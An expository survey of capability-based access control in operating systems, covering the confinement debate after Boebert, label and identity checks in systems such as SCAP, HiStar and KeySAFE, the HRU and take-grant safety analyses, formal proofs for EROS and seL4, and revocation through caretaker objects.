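In a 2003 comment that Miller and Shapiro quote, Boebert called his own paper "no more than an offhand remark" and said it mattered historically because it prompted a paper by Kain and Landwehr. According to Miller and Shapiro, that later paper supports its own impossibility claim about object-capability systems only by citing and summarizing Boebert.

Leichter (2015), in *Do capabilities work?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, called *Capability Myths Demolished* a nice piece of work but complained that it cheats. He wrote that whenever someone says access control lists can do something capabilities cannot, the paper extends the capability model to do it, but leaves out the possibility that supporters of access control lists might extend their model too. His example of such an extended model was VMS, an operating system that combined a file's own list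 with lists for the process, the group and the whole system, so that a list associated with the running program could take effect.

Bill Frantz, who had worked on KeyKOS, replied that the paper used no extensions and compared misunderstandings of the capability model with the model itself. The systems that embodied the model dated from the 1970s, Hydra from 1971 and the Cambridge CAP computer and KeyKOS from later in that decade.

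The dates support Frantz on confinement. Cohen and Jefferson's *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* had already listed confinement among the problems that Hydra's mechanisms were meant to solve. Hardy's patent, which describes the factory and the separate storage of capabilities and data, was filed nine months before Boebert presented his attack, so the defenders did not invent these features to answer him.

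Leichter has a stronger case about the comparison with access control lists. Two of the "no" entries for lists in the paper's table apply only "in practice", so the paper judges lists partly by the products that existed but capability systems by their best designs. The factory is also, in one sense, an addition to capabilities, since Hardy himself said they were not enough without it. If trusted programs count in favour of capability systems, they should count in favour of access control lists too. But these objections affect only which approach is better. Capability systems can confine a program even if an access-control-list system could do everything a factory does.

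Miller and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the object-capability model is the "true" one because all known major capability systems use it. Their examples include Amoeba, which they had earlier named as a password capability system on which Boebert's attack works. A system that is called a capability system, or even appears on their list, may therefore not be able to confine a program. A buyer has to check whether it keeps capabilities separate from data.

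Peter Gutmann objected that anyone can demolish "myths" by choosing examples carefully and proposing theoretical solutions that don't have to work in practice. This is unfair to the factory, at least. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that KeyKOS had been in production use since 1983, and Rajunas and colleagues say in *Security in KeyKOS* that its programmers created objects almost entirely through factories. This is good evidence that people could get work done with factories, but weaker evidence that factories were secure, because the second paper does not report any attempt to get data out of a confined program.

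Rajunas and colleagues planned an administrator program and a database of every connection in the system, to answer complaints like Karger's about finding out who has access to a resource. The same paper reports that in 1986 the program did not exist and the database was a prototype.

Leichter also thought the paper chose examples that suited capabilities. He offered a policy that only people working in "Area 51" may use a certain file, where the system has to test whether someone works there rather than consult an existing list. Frantz thought he had already dealt with this example. A capability system can give everyone who works in Area 51 today a capability for the file, but a person who moves to another job tomorrow still holds it. Some program has to check whether the person still works there at each use, or cut off access when they leave.

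## The case for adding labels and identity checks

Frantz's answer to the Area 51 example involves a second check, because some program has to find out who works there today. Several designers in the 1980s wanted to build such checks into the system. They thought capabilities were a good base, because a program can reach only what somebody has handed it. But they held that an organization with one policy for everybody also needs a check that no holder of a capability can waive.

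The check can use labels or identities. A label, such as a clearance or classification, is a mark on data or a program that the system checks whenever data moves. Under the \*-property, a label on the income records restricts what the tax program writes after reading them, which a capability for the records does not do. An identity check tests whether whoever presents a capability is the subject who is supposed to have it.

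### When the system checks access

Kain and Landwehr (1987), in *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems*, sorted capability machines by what happens to a capability's access rights at each stage of its life. They had presented the work at a conference in 1986. Karger applied their questions to several machines, including PSOS, his own design SCAP, and Honeywell's Secure Ada Target (SAT), which grew out of Boebert's work:

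| Event | System 250 | PSOS | SAT | SCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system creates a capability | inserts rights | inserts rights | inserts no rights | inserts no rights |
| The security attributes of the memory segment change | rights stay the same | rights stay the same | rights stay the same | system flags the capability for a later change |
| A program copies the capability | rights stay the same | trusted software updates the rights | rights stay the same | rights stay the same |
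| The system prepares the capability for use | rights stay the same | rights stay the same | system grants the most the policy allows | system cuts the rights to fit the policy |
| A program uses the capability | processor checks the rights | processor checks the rights | processor checks the rights | processor checks the rights |

Karger considered the first row the most important. Unlike System 250, SAT and SCAP work out a capability's rights only when a program is about to use it, and by then the system knows which program is making the request.

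Kain and Landwehr showed that a system cannot enforce the military policy if it lets capabilities travel under the same rules as data, and warned that a casual reader might think this safe. In their taxonomy, they identified one class of designs that cannot enforce the two rules for classified information and two designs that can.

This result shows that a system needs some further control if capabilities can go wherever data can, as Boebert's attack assumes. Miller and colleagues agree. The result doesn't show that any particular machine meets that condition, and KeyKOS doesn't meet it.

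Secure Computing Corporation (1997), in an assessment of several operating systems, wrote that a system can supply the missing control by checking either when a program receives a capability or when it uses one. The assessors found neither check in Spring, a microkernel operating system. They concluded that Spring could not support any policy that required information to flow only one way between two processes.

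The Spring operating system poses a problem for both sides. Its kernel protects capabilities, so a program cannot make one out of ordinary data. Each capability also records the user who originally received it, and the system limits the capability's rights according to that user's entry in an access control list. Neither feature was enough, because separating capabilities from data does not help if every connection carries both, and recording a user's name in a capability does not stop someone who steals it unless the system checks that name against the thief's.

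The assessors' "any policy" is probably too strong, however, since Miller and Shapiro's integer channel achieves a one-way flow with a little trusted code.

### SCAP's label check

SCAP, short for "secure capability architecture", lets programs copy and store capabilities freely. The check comes when a program uses one:

1. The program presents a capability for the first time.
2. The processor does not find it in its cache of approved capabilities, so it hands control to the security kernel.
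3. The kernel compares the label of the running process with the label of the object.
4. The kernel loads the capability into the cache with whatever rights the policy allows, or refuses to load it.
5. Later uses go straight through the cache.

In Karger's missile example, the trajectory program contains a capability to read and write a Low file. When a user with higher clearance runs the program, the kernel reduces that capability to read-only. A Trojan horse in the program can still read her secret data but cannot copy it into the Low file. The same check would stop Boebert's attack at the fourth step, because Bob could obtain Alice's capability but not write with it.

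Karger put the comparison of clearances in the kernel's software rather than in the processor, partly to keep the hardware fast and partly so that an organization could replace the military rules with a different policy.

This design also addresses his complaint that confinement in Hydra and PSOS broke honest software. A program that works at a single level and breaks no rules will run on SCAP without changes. Programs that serve several levels must be designed more carefully. For example, if the trajectory program records who used it, its author must either classify the records at the highest level or keep a separate file for each level. Some programs, such as one that lowers a document's classification, must also be exempt from the rules, and somebody has to verify them as carefully as the kernel.

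Labels don't help when the thief and the victim have the same clearance. For this case, Karger added an access control list to each object. When the thief first tries to use his saved copy of the victim's capability, the kernel checks the list for her data, finds that he has no access, and refuses. A security officer can also read the list to see who may use the data. When the list changes, the kernel clears the cached entries for that object, so the change takes effect at once.

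The thief can still get the data by having the program copy it into a second file that the victim may write and the thief may read. Karger acknowledged this and considered it unavoidable in any system that leaves access to the users' discretion. Only labels would stop the copy, and only if the administrators had given the two users different ones.

Karger expected the checks to add little overhead with a large enough cache. SAT instead used a complex coprocessor to handle capabilities. The SAT program later became LOCK. Cryptosmith's *LOCK* reports that the developers deployed a couple dozen systems in military command centers, and calls the project "modestly successful".

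### Capabilities that work for only one holder

The Monash system, which used secret strings as capabilities, made stolen write passwords useless with less overhead. The operating system gave every process a secret number, called its lockword, that the process could not see. Whenever a process presented a write password, the system combined the password with that process's lockword using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that restores the original value when applied twice with the same number.

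Suppose the true password is P and the user's lockword is L. Her process holds P ⊕ L, and the system recovers P by applying L again. To run the tax program, she chooses a number V and starts a process whose lockword is L ⊕ V. She then gives it P ⊕ L ⊕ V as the password for the tax return. The new process's lockword turns this back into P, so the program can write the return. If the maker has hidden a write password in the program, the lockword makes it useless.

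Karger considered this equivalent to SCAP as a solution to the confinement problem, although the user's process makes the decision when it passes the capability rather than when the program uses it. But Monash did not scramble read passwords, so anyone could use one that leaked.

*A secure identity-based capability system* (Gong, 1989) describes capabilities that include the subject's identity. If Alice leaves her capability in the Low segment and Bob copies it, the copy still carries Alice's identity, so the system can reject it when Bob tries to use it. To give Bob access, Alice has to go through the system, which can apply a policy and record the transfer.

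Gong designed ICAP for networked computers, where no single kernel holds everyone's capabilities. It used a list of exceptions to revoke access quickly and a tree of transfers to revoke it completely. Gong said that ICAP needed much less storage than existing designs, but claimed only the "potential" for lower cost and better speed.

An identity in the capability makes each transfer visible, but somebody still has to decide which transfers to allow. Sandhu and Suri (1993), in *A distributed capability-based architecture for the Transform model*, extended Gong's design with rules for this. They give every subject and object a type that never changes. A rule then has the form

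`grant(u, v, o, x) = {y, z}`

which means that a subject of type u with right x to an object of type o may give a subject of type v the rights y and z, and no others.

The recipient can therefore get a different right from the one the giver holds. In one of their examples, a scientist who owns a document needs two approvals before releasing it. She can grant a security officer and a patent officer only the right to review it. Each officer can turn that right into an approval and return it to her. Once she holds both approvals as well as ownership, the system lets her obtain the right to release the document.

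The same kind of rule could stop Boebert's attack if low-clearance and high-clearance programs had different types and the rule forbade granting write-Low from one to the other. It would not stop Bob from passing on information through a file he is allowed to write, because the rules govern rights, not file contents.

*Discretionary Capability Confinement* (Fong, 2006) moves the check to before the program runs. Fong worked with Java, where an object reference can act as a capability and its type limits which operations the holder can call. He accepted the criticism that ordinary capabilities cannot stop a program from passing on a capability it has received, and added type rules to prevent this.

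His example is a game whose players download new characters from the internet. A hero can have sidekicks, and each sidekick receives a reference that lets it only query its hero's state. But in Java, a malicious sidekick can convert this reference to the more powerful `Hero` type and cheat by attaching more sidekicks to its hero.

In Fong's system, the programmer sorts types into domains and declares which domains trust which. Code may not create an object of a type that does not trust it, or convert a reference into one of that type, so the sidekick's conversion fails. References move freely within a domain, but a reference of such a type can enter another domain only if code explicitly passes it as an argument. Each method has a policy that limits which of these references it may pass and where it may pass them.

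The computer that receives the code can check these rules without trusting whoever wrote the code, and Fong implemented the scheme in a standard Java virtual machine. Part of the problem he solved arises only in languages like Java. Miller and Shapiro's integer reader is a separate object, so its holder cannot convert it to a stronger type. Earlier Java systems had used intermediate objects in a similar way, which also let them revoke access. Fong's rules avoid the intermediaries, but they control only references, so a number can still pass from one domain to another.

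### Labels that follow the data

In the military scheme, administrators set the labels. Some operating systems of the 2000s let ordinary users create their own and treated the power to remove a label as something like a capability. In HiStar, for example, a user can mark a file with a category of "taint", and whoever creates the category gets the exclusive right to remove that taint.

In simplified form, if S(x) is the set of categories on x, data may move from x to y only when

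S(x) ⊆ S(y)

so y must carry every category that x carries. A program with the right to remove a category can ignore that category in the comparison.

HiStar's developers tried this on ClamAV, a virus scanner, which poses the same problem as the tax program. The scanner has to read all the user's private files, while a companion program needs the network to download descriptions of new viruses. On HiStar the private files are tainted, and reading them taints the scanner, which can then no longer send anything to the network or to its companion. A separate 110-line program, which has the right to remove the taint, launches the scanner and reports its findings to the user.

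A factory could also produce a scanner with no network connection. But its user would have to account for all the scanner's connections, including any files it shared with the program that downloads updates. With labels, the two programs can share files, and the system blocks only the flows that would carry private data out.

The user still has to trust the 110 lines, and how much protection they provide depends on what they release. A program can easily reduce a scanner's findings to a fixed message. But if the tax program's return were tainted, the program that removed the taint so the user could mail the return would have to detect a copy of her income records hidden in a comment field.

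In *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues report that they built a Unix-like environment with "acceptable performance", almost entirely in a library that nobody has to trust. HiStar has no all-powerful administrator account, and the kernel is its only fully trusted code. Even the program that logs users in is untrusted. Flume, another system from the same period, brought similar labels to ordinary Linux processes by placing a monitoring program between them and the kernel, so users could keep their existing operating system.

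### The reply from KeyKOS

The designers of KeyKOS knew of proposals to add a security field to every capability and check it at each use. Rajunas and colleagues called this "a poor idea". They thought central checking would slow the system and go against the principle that a capability guarantees access. They also thought the kernel was the wrong place for a policy, because the things an organization wants to protect are not recognizable there. For example, the payroll program works with payroll records, but the kernel handles only pages and nodes.

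In their view, labels are necessary in systems where a program can name any file by guessing. In KeyKOS, the connections that let programs communicate matter instead. An operator who trusts those connections can use them to work out the correct classification for a program's output.

*The Confused Deputy*, an essay from the KeyKOS project, says that in some systems that combined capabilities with traditional mechanisms, the disadvantages of both outweighed the advantages.

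This reply to Boebert works because a partitioned system can stop his attack without checking labels at each use. But an organization with classified data still has to express its policy in the system, and the KeyKOS developers designed KeySAFE for this purpose. As Secure Computing Corporation describes it, KeySAFE divides the programs and objects on a machine into labeled compartments and puts a trusted program called a guard at the boundary of each one. Programs inside a compartment pass capabilities to one another without a check, since they have the same label. A capability that crosses a boundary has to go through a guard.

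KeySAFE checks capabilities when a program receives them, which is one of the two controls that Secure Computing traced to Kain and Landwehr. KeySAFE's developers argued that checking at use would defeat the purpose of a capability, and that checking on receipt should be more efficient because a program usually receives a capability once but uses it many times. The assessors rejected the efficiency argument because the server that manages an object may be able to look up the policy quickly when a request arrives, whereas a guard may first have to contact that server.

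Secure Computing's assessors were also unconvinced by the factory. Its patent was the only document they had that described it in detail. By their reading, creating a factory involves at least nine programs besides the kernel, and the patent does not explain which of these the maker and the customer must each trust. Secure Computing had developed LOCK, so it was hardly a neutral judge, but the complaint is fair. A policy built from trusted programs can be trusted only as far as those programs have been analyzed, and the assessors could not evaluate KeySAFE's implementation from the documents they had.

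KeySAFE greatly narrows the disagreement. Both sides accept labels and a check that ordinary programs cannot waive, but they disagree about whether the check belongs at the boundary of a compartment or at every object.

### When the second check is worth its cost

A person who wants to keep Solitaire out of her email does not need labels or identity checks, because she alone decides what the game receives.

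Under capabilities alone, an employee who can reach both a customer database and an outside program can connect the two, and the system will treat the connection as legitimate. An employer who does not want to rely on her judgement can add a guard or a label check, which takes that decision away from her. Giving her fewer capabilities would also work, unless her job requires access to both.

Administrators also need to be able to change a central policy after people have received their capabilities. When someone leaves Area 51, SCAP's administrators can edit one list, and every copy of that person's capability stops working at its next use. In a system like KeyKOS, administrators can revoke access only if someone anticipated the change and gave out access through an intermediate object that an administrator can destroy.

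The advantage of labels is clearest when data must stay restricted after a program has copied it. If an authorized program pastes salaries from a file into a spreadsheet, the capability for the salary file does not control the spreadsheet. A compartment can control it, but only by keeping the whole spreadsheet inside. HiStar's labels allow finer distinctions, since each user can have her own category and a file can carry several. However, a program that reads from many sources accumulates all their categories, and it can then send its results almost nowhere until programs with the right to remove those categories release the results.

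## Can the spread of access be calculated and proved in advance?

Before a user gives her photo editor a capability for her picture folder, she needs to know which other programs could end up with it. Computer scientists call this the safety question, which asks whether a given subject can ever obtain a given right under the current access rights and the rules for changing them. Boebert answered it for his machine by finding a sequence of steps that gives Bob a right he should not have. The defenders have a harder job because they must show that no sequence of any length would do this, even though programs can keep creating new programs and files indefinitely.

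### The Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman theorem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could answer the safety question for every system. They started from the access matrix and added exact rules for changing it. In their model, a designer writes a finite list of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of steps, which can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or a resource. For example, the command that lets a file's owner share it with a friend amounts to this:

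`if own in (owner, file) then enter read into (friend, file)`

A system "leaks" a right if some sequence of commands adds that right to a cell that did not contain it. This counts as a leak even if the command immediately deletes the right, because a program could read the file in between.

Every useful system leaks in this sense, since owners share files. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised removing trusted subjects, including the one about to give the right away, from the matrix before asking whether the right can leak. The answer then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right on their own.

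They proved that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can tell, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed that the commands of a protection system can imitate any such machine:

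- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the cell's subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another right of this kind, which belongs to the subject for the cell that the machine is scanning.
- Each possible move becomes a command. Suppose the machine is in state q and reads X, and its rules tell it to write Y, move left and enter state p. The command checks that the current subject has the rights q and X, deletes both, gives it Y, and gives p to the subject on its left.
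- When the machine moves onto unused tape, a command creates a new subject.

The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that answered every safety question could therefore also tell whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

Harrison and colleagues then strengthened the result by simulating a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine. This gave them a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide, for every starting matrix, whether a right can leak.

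Miller and Shapiro explain in a footnote that the theorem shows it is possible, and "depressingly easy", to design rules that make it undecidable whether a system is safe. They also cite three protection systems for which researchers had shown that the question is decidable. Their footnote corrects a misreading, since people often take the theorem to mean that nobody can ever establish whether a system is safe.

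Harrison and colleagues had given the same warning. They compared their result to the fact that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is not. They wrote that people who verify operating systems would have to consider restricted or individual cases.

Harrison and colleagues examined two restrictions. If no command can create anything, the matrix cannot grow and the calculation will always finish, though it may take impractically long. The calculation will also always finish if each command performs only one step, but then no command can both create a file and make its creator the owner. They considered such systems too limited to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in the proof of how much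 computation this second case requires.

### The take-grant model

A capability system has a few fixed rules for passing access, so its designers don't need an algorithm that works for every possible set of commands. Jones, Lipton and Snyder published an algorithm for one such set in 1976, the same year as the undecidability theorem. Their take-grant model draws a system as a graph, with arrows labelled with rights. Some nodes are subjects, which can act, and others are passive objects such as files. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, gives the four rules:

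- Take: if Alice has the take right over Bob, she can acquire any right that Bob has.
- Grant: if Alice has the grant right over Bob, she can give him any right that she has.
- Create: Alice can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: Alice can give up any of her rights.

The following graph has the same shape as one of Bishop's examples but uses names from the tax case. The income records and the tax return are passive objects, and the other four nodes are subjects.

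| Holder | Right | Over |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | read | Income records |
| Tax program | take | Launcher |
| Tax program | write | Tax return |
| Mail program | read | Tax return |
| Mail program | grant | Plug-in |

The plug-in can obtain the right to read the tax return because the mail program has that right and can grant it to the plug-in in one step.

The plug-in cannot obtain the right to read the income records. The tax program can take that right from the launcher but cannot pass it to the mail program or the plug-in. The tax program can write to the return and the mail program can read from it, but this transfers only data, not rights. No take or grant arrow connects the launcher or the tax program to the mail program or the plug-in. Creating new nodes doesn't help, because the creator can share its rights over a new node only along existing take and grant arrows. Two unconnected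 groups of objects stay unconnected for the same reason.

The direction of an arrow matters less than it seems to. The tax program has the take right over the launcher, which suggests that rights can flow only from the launcher to the tax program. But if both cooperate, the launcher can also obtain the tax program's right to write to the return:

1. The launcher creates a new node, with take and grant rights over it.
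2. The tax program takes the grant right over the new node from the launcher.
3. The tax program grants the new node the right to write to the return.
4. The launcher takes that right from the new node.

Bishop calls a group of subjects joined by take and grant arrows an island. Any right that one member has, every other member can get. Rights can cross between islands through passive objects, but only along certain patterns of take and grant arrows, which he calls bridges. An algorithm can therefore answer a safety question by looking for a chain of islands and bridges from a subject that can get the right to one that can deliver it. The tax graph has two islands and no bridge between them.

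This takes time proportional to the size of the starting graph, even though subjects can create any number of nodes. Unlimited creation therefore does not by itself make the safety question undecidable.

### Transfers of rights and transfers of information

The plug-in can still get the contents of the income records. The tax program takes the right to read the records and copies them into the return. The mail program grants the plug-in the right to read the return, and the plug-in reads the copy.

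*The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979), by Bishop and Snyder, introduced the terms "de jure transfer" and "de facto transfer". In a de jure transfer, a user acquires the right to read the information directly. In a de facto transfer, the user gets the information, usually as a copy and with someone's help, but doesn't necessarily get that right. The paper added four rules for de facto transfers to the take-grant model. For example, if one subject can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass from the writer to the reader.

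Bishop later showed that the conditions for the two kinds of transfer have nearly the same form. Both require a chain of islands. A right can cross between islands only over a bridge, while information can also cross along read and write arrows, as it does in the tax graph. An algorithm can check either condition in time proportional to the size of the graph.

Bishop had this similarity in mind when he called the two transfers fundamentally the same. Under his rules, rights can move along far fewer paths than information can, and he wrote that capabilities "cannot be handed around like the contents of a file". He was therefore not endorsing Boebert's premise that capabilities can go wherever data can.

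### Using what is known about a program's behaviour

A take-grant calculation assumes that every subject will do anything the rules allow, as if every program were hostile. Miller and Shapiro call the result an arrangement-only bound, because it depends only on who holds which rights at the start. If the calculation shows that a right cannot spread, the user can rely on that result, but otherwise she learns only that the right might spread.

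She can often do better if she knows what some of the programs do. Suppose she wants to be able to withdraw the photo editor's access to her pictures. She can give the editor a reference to a caretaker, a small object that forwards messages to the picture folder until she tells it to stop. David Redell described this pattern in 1974. The references then form a chain:

photo editor → caretaker → picture folder → holiday photo

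The user needs to know whether the editor could get a direct reference to the folder, because the editor could keep using it after the caretaker stopped forwarding messages. An analysis of the arrangement alone can't rule this out, since the caretaker has a reference to the folder and a hostile caretaker could send it to the editor in a reply. However, the caretaker is a few lines of code written specifically not to do this. Miller and Shapiro call an answer that takes such knowledge into account a partially behavioral bound.

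Spiessens and Van Roy, in *A Practical Formal Model for Safety Analysis in Capability-Based Systems*, developed a way to calculate these bounds. They found that the take-grant model could not describe the caretaker accurately. If the editor has the take right over the caretaker, it can take the reference to the folder. If it has the grant right instead, it can give the caretaker a right to reach the editor, and under the model's assumptions the caretaker will use that right to hand over the folder.

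In their own model, a reference gives its holder only the right to call the program it leads to. What passes between them depends on how both behave. Each program has a list of up to eight behaviours, which come from three distinctions:

- whether the program makes a call or answers one;
- whether it hands something over or accepts it;
- whether it exchanges references or data.

For example, the editor can give the caretaker a reference in a call only if the editor passes references when it makes calls and the caretaker accepts references when it receives calls. The analyst assumes that any uninspected program has all eight behaviours. A model checker can then add every transfer these behaviours permit, repeating until it finds no new ones.

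Eight behaviours were still not enough. Any caretaker that could pass the editor a reference to the holiday photo could also pass it the reference to the folder. Spiessens and Van Roy therefore added relay behaviours, for a program that passes on references it receives but not the ones it started with. The caretaker relays in both directions, and the folder never hands out a reference to itself. The two kinds of analysis then give these answers:

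| Can the photo editor get a direct reference to... | Arrangement only | Caretaker's and folder's behaviour known |
|---|---|---|
| the holiday photo? | maybe | maybe |
| the picture folder? | maybe | no |

The "no" holds whatever code the editor contains, because the model still assumes that the editor will do everything it can.

The calculation also shows that the user has to trust the folder. If the folder returned a reference to itself, the caretaker would relay it to the editor like any other. The editor could also get the folder through a photo if each photo had a reference to the folder that contains it. Miller and Shapiro mention the assumption about the folder in a footnote to their caretaker code, where a programmer could easily miss it.

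Spiessens and Van Roy found a similar hidden condition when they modelled the one-way channel between Alice and Bob. The channel keeps high data from reaching Alice only if she cannot observe when Bob uses it. If his use caused an error she could see, he could send her a message by choosing when to cause one. They advise analysts to assume that any program that answers calls can also pass data, unless its programmer has specifically prevented this.

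To handle programs that can create unlimited new programs, the proof assumes that a parent program has a reference to itself and can behave in every way its offspring can. It shows that the offspring then cannot spread access or data among the original programs any further than the parent could alone. The checker can therefore ignore creation and still give a reliable "no".

The model has two limits. It only lets access grow, so it cannot represent the moment when the caretaker stops forwarding. Spiessens and Van Roy planned to use two caretakers instead, one for before the user withdraws access and one for after. The answer also depends on how accurately the analyst describes each program. If the real caretaker has a bug that returns the folder, the calculated "no" is wrong. Ruling out such bugs requires proofs about the code itself.

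### The EROS confinement proof

In *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000), Shapiro and Weber described mathematically how EROS handles capabilities, and proved that a new program will be confined if its initial capabilities pass the constructor's checks. Heiser (2002) describes EROS as a redesign of KeyKOS.

This proof is about a model of EROS and assumes that the kernel and the constructor behave as the model describes. Shapiro acknowledged on a mailing list that there could "certainly" be bugs. He thought EROS was still much better off than systems that follow POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, because POSIX has no comprehensive definition of correct behaviour. Without one, nobody can prove that a system is correct or even say exactly what would count as a security bug.

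### The seL4 proofs

*seL4 enforces integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) proves two security properties for the C code of seL4, an operating system microkernel that controls access with capabilities. A microkernel provides only basic services such as memory, threads and messages. Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, checked the proof.

One example is a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different classifications, without letting information pass between the networks. A router inside the device carries the traffic. It runs a full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could realistically verify. To switch networks, a small program called the router manager shuts down the old router, removes all its access, and starts a fresh one connected to the other network.

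A running system like this may contain hundreds of thousands of capabilities. The analyst therefore groups the kernel's objects under a few labels, such as "router" and "router manager", and writes a policy that sets out what each label may do to the others. Sewell and colleagues proved that the kernel enforces two limits on any program that meets their conditions:

- Authority confinement: no action by the program can spread access rights beyond what the policy allows.
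- Integrity: the program cannot change anything that the policy does not allow it to change.

"Authority" here means something close to permission, because it refers to rights that the kernel records. A router that the policy connects only to the first network can therefore never acquire access to the second, even if an attacker takes over its copy of Linux.

Working with real code exposed details that a drawn graph would leave out. For instance, the kernel checks a program's capability when the program starts sending a message, but for speed it doesn't check again when the message goes through. A program that lost the capability in between could still complete the transfer. Sewell and colleagues therefore had to count a waiting program as having access even if it no longer held a capability for the channel.

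The conditions limit what the result can show about delegation. If one component can send capabilities to another, the policy must treat each as having complete control over the other, which in effect makes them a single component. The theorem is therefore useful for keeping the router away from a network, but not for analyzing a photo editor and a plug-in that exchange capabilities without trusting each other.

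The theorem also leaves out any component powerful enough to break the policy. The router manager can reach every network, so somebody has to verify its code separately. The system must start in an arrangement that fits the policy. As of 2011, Sewell and colleagues had not proved that their example does, nor had they applied the theorem to a large system.

The result also depends on an earlier proof that the C code follows its specification. For that proof, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, in *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the kernel's assembly code were correct. Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, describes a chain of proofs that extends to the compiled binary, which reduces the need to trust the compiler. The 2011 theorem limits only what a program can change. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, later addressed what a program can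 learn.

### Proving the caretaker's code

The seL4 theorem does not distinguish between the parts of a component, so it cannot show that a caretaker inside one protects the folder. To show that, a programmer needs to prove that her code works correctly alongside code she has never seen. A program logic, a set of rules for proving statements about code, can support such a proof if its rules account for what unknown code cannot do.

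Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) developed a proof method in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. The programmer states a property that must always hold for her object's private state. She then proves that everything her code passes to the outside is safe for any program to use. It follows that no outside program can break the property, and she doesn't have to describe the outside programs.

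They gave machine-checked proofs for several patterns, including the caretaker and the membrane. A membrane is a caretaker that also wraps every reference passing through it. If the folder returned a reference to itself through a membrane, the editor would receive another wrapped reference, which the user could also withdraw. The proofs assume a small model language in which unknown code cannot forge references or look inside other objects.

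*Cerise* (Georges, Guéneau and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to machine code. Its proofs, also machine-checked, concern an idealized processor that keeps capabilities distinct from ordinary data, and they hold when the unknown code is any sequence of instructions. The proofs apply to a real machine only if its hardware enforces the same rules.

In *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025), Drossopoulou, Mackay and colleagues consider a module that has to call unknown code partway through its work. Their logic includes statements about which capabilities the unknown code can reach. The programmer can use these to show that the call cannot have a particular effect, because the unknown code cannot get the capability it would need.

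## Can a holder be stopped from lending or passing on access?

A photo editor with access to a user's picture folder could hand that access to a plug-in, or keep it and fetch pictures whenever the plug-in asks. The user may also want the access back next month. Critics of capabilities often treat all this as one worry about delegation, but it contains three separate wishes. Let Alice be a program that gives Bob a capability for Carol, and let Ted be a program that Bob can talk to:

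- Bob cannot pass his capability for Carol to Ted.
- Bob cannot use Carol on Ted's behalf.
- Alice can withdraw Bob's access later.

A designer can satisfy the first wish without the second, and the third without either of the others.

### Forbidding copies

A copy flag, a mark inside each capability that a program can turn off but never on again, would satisfy the first wish. Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, thought this scheme made capabilities "virtually useless". Programs normally pass a capability to a subroutine by copying it, so with the flag off, Bob could not call a routine to sort Carol's pictures for him. Identity-based capabilities such as Gong's let Bob copy the capability, but the copy does not work when Ted tries to use it.

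Suppose a ban of either kind works perfectly. Bob can still serve as Ted's proxy:

1. Ted asks Bob to read the third picture.
2. Bob sends Carol the request as his own.
3. Carol returns the picture to Bob.
4. Bob sends it to Ted.

Carol has no reason to refuse the request, because it comes from Bob, who is permitted to use her. The ban denies Ted permission to use Carol, but through Bob he still has the authority to do anything with her that Bob can do. The same four steps work under access control lists, because Carol would find Bob's name on her list. To satisfy the second wish, a designer has to cut the connection between Bob and Ted or know enough about Bob's code to rule out the relay.

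This argument assumes that Bob is willing to help, keeps running, and has a good two-way connection to Ted. A ban on copying achieves more when one of these assumptions fails.

A slow connection limits how much Ted gets. At ten bits per second, Bob would need about 46 days to relay a five-megabyte picture, but a short command to delete the picture would get through in seconds. A slow connection therefore protects large secrets much better than it protects against damage. If Bob can send to Ted but not hear from him, Ted may receive pictures but cannot choose which ones.

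If Bob goes offline, Ted loses access. Similarly, a plug-in that reaches the user's pictures through a photo editor acting as its proxy loses them when the user deletes the editor, though it would have kept access if it held a copy of the capability. The ban on copying capabilities therefore limits how long access can outlast the program that received it.

Bob may also be honest but careless. A programmer might accidentally include the folder's reference in a message to a plug-in, and a ban on copying would block that mistake. Programmers rarely build relays by accident, but they do build them for convenience. An editor that offers every plug-in an "open any picture" command is a relay, and the ban would not prevent it.

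Banning delegation can also push people to share their accounts, which is worse. In the 2015 mailing-list discussion in which Leichter criticized capabilities, one participant imagined a chief executive who needs a file for tomorrow's board meeting after the system administrator has gone home. A colleague says, "here, use my account." The executive can now reach everything the colleague can, and any log will show the colleague's name. A capability for that file would have given the executive much less access.

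### Withdrawing access with a pair of forwarders

Chander, Mitchell and Dean wrote in 2001 that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". This is true if Alice gives Bob a direct reference to Carol, because only Bob can then remove it. Redell pointed out that sending Bob a weaker replacement does not help, since he can keep both capabilities. Alice also cannot rely on searching Bob's memory for the capability, even if she has the power to do so, because Bob may move copies during the search or may already have sent some to other programs.

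Redell's answer was the caretaker, which spares Alice from giving Bob a direct reference at all. Miller and colleagues build it from two small objects, a forwarder F and a revoker R:

1. Alice creates F and R. F sends every message it receives to R, and R sends it on to Carol.
2. Alice gives Bob a reference to F and keeps the reference to R for herself.
3. Bob uses F as if it were Carol.
4. When Alice wants to end his access, she tells R to stop, and R drops its reference to Carol.
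5. Bob still holds F, but his messages no longer reach Carol.

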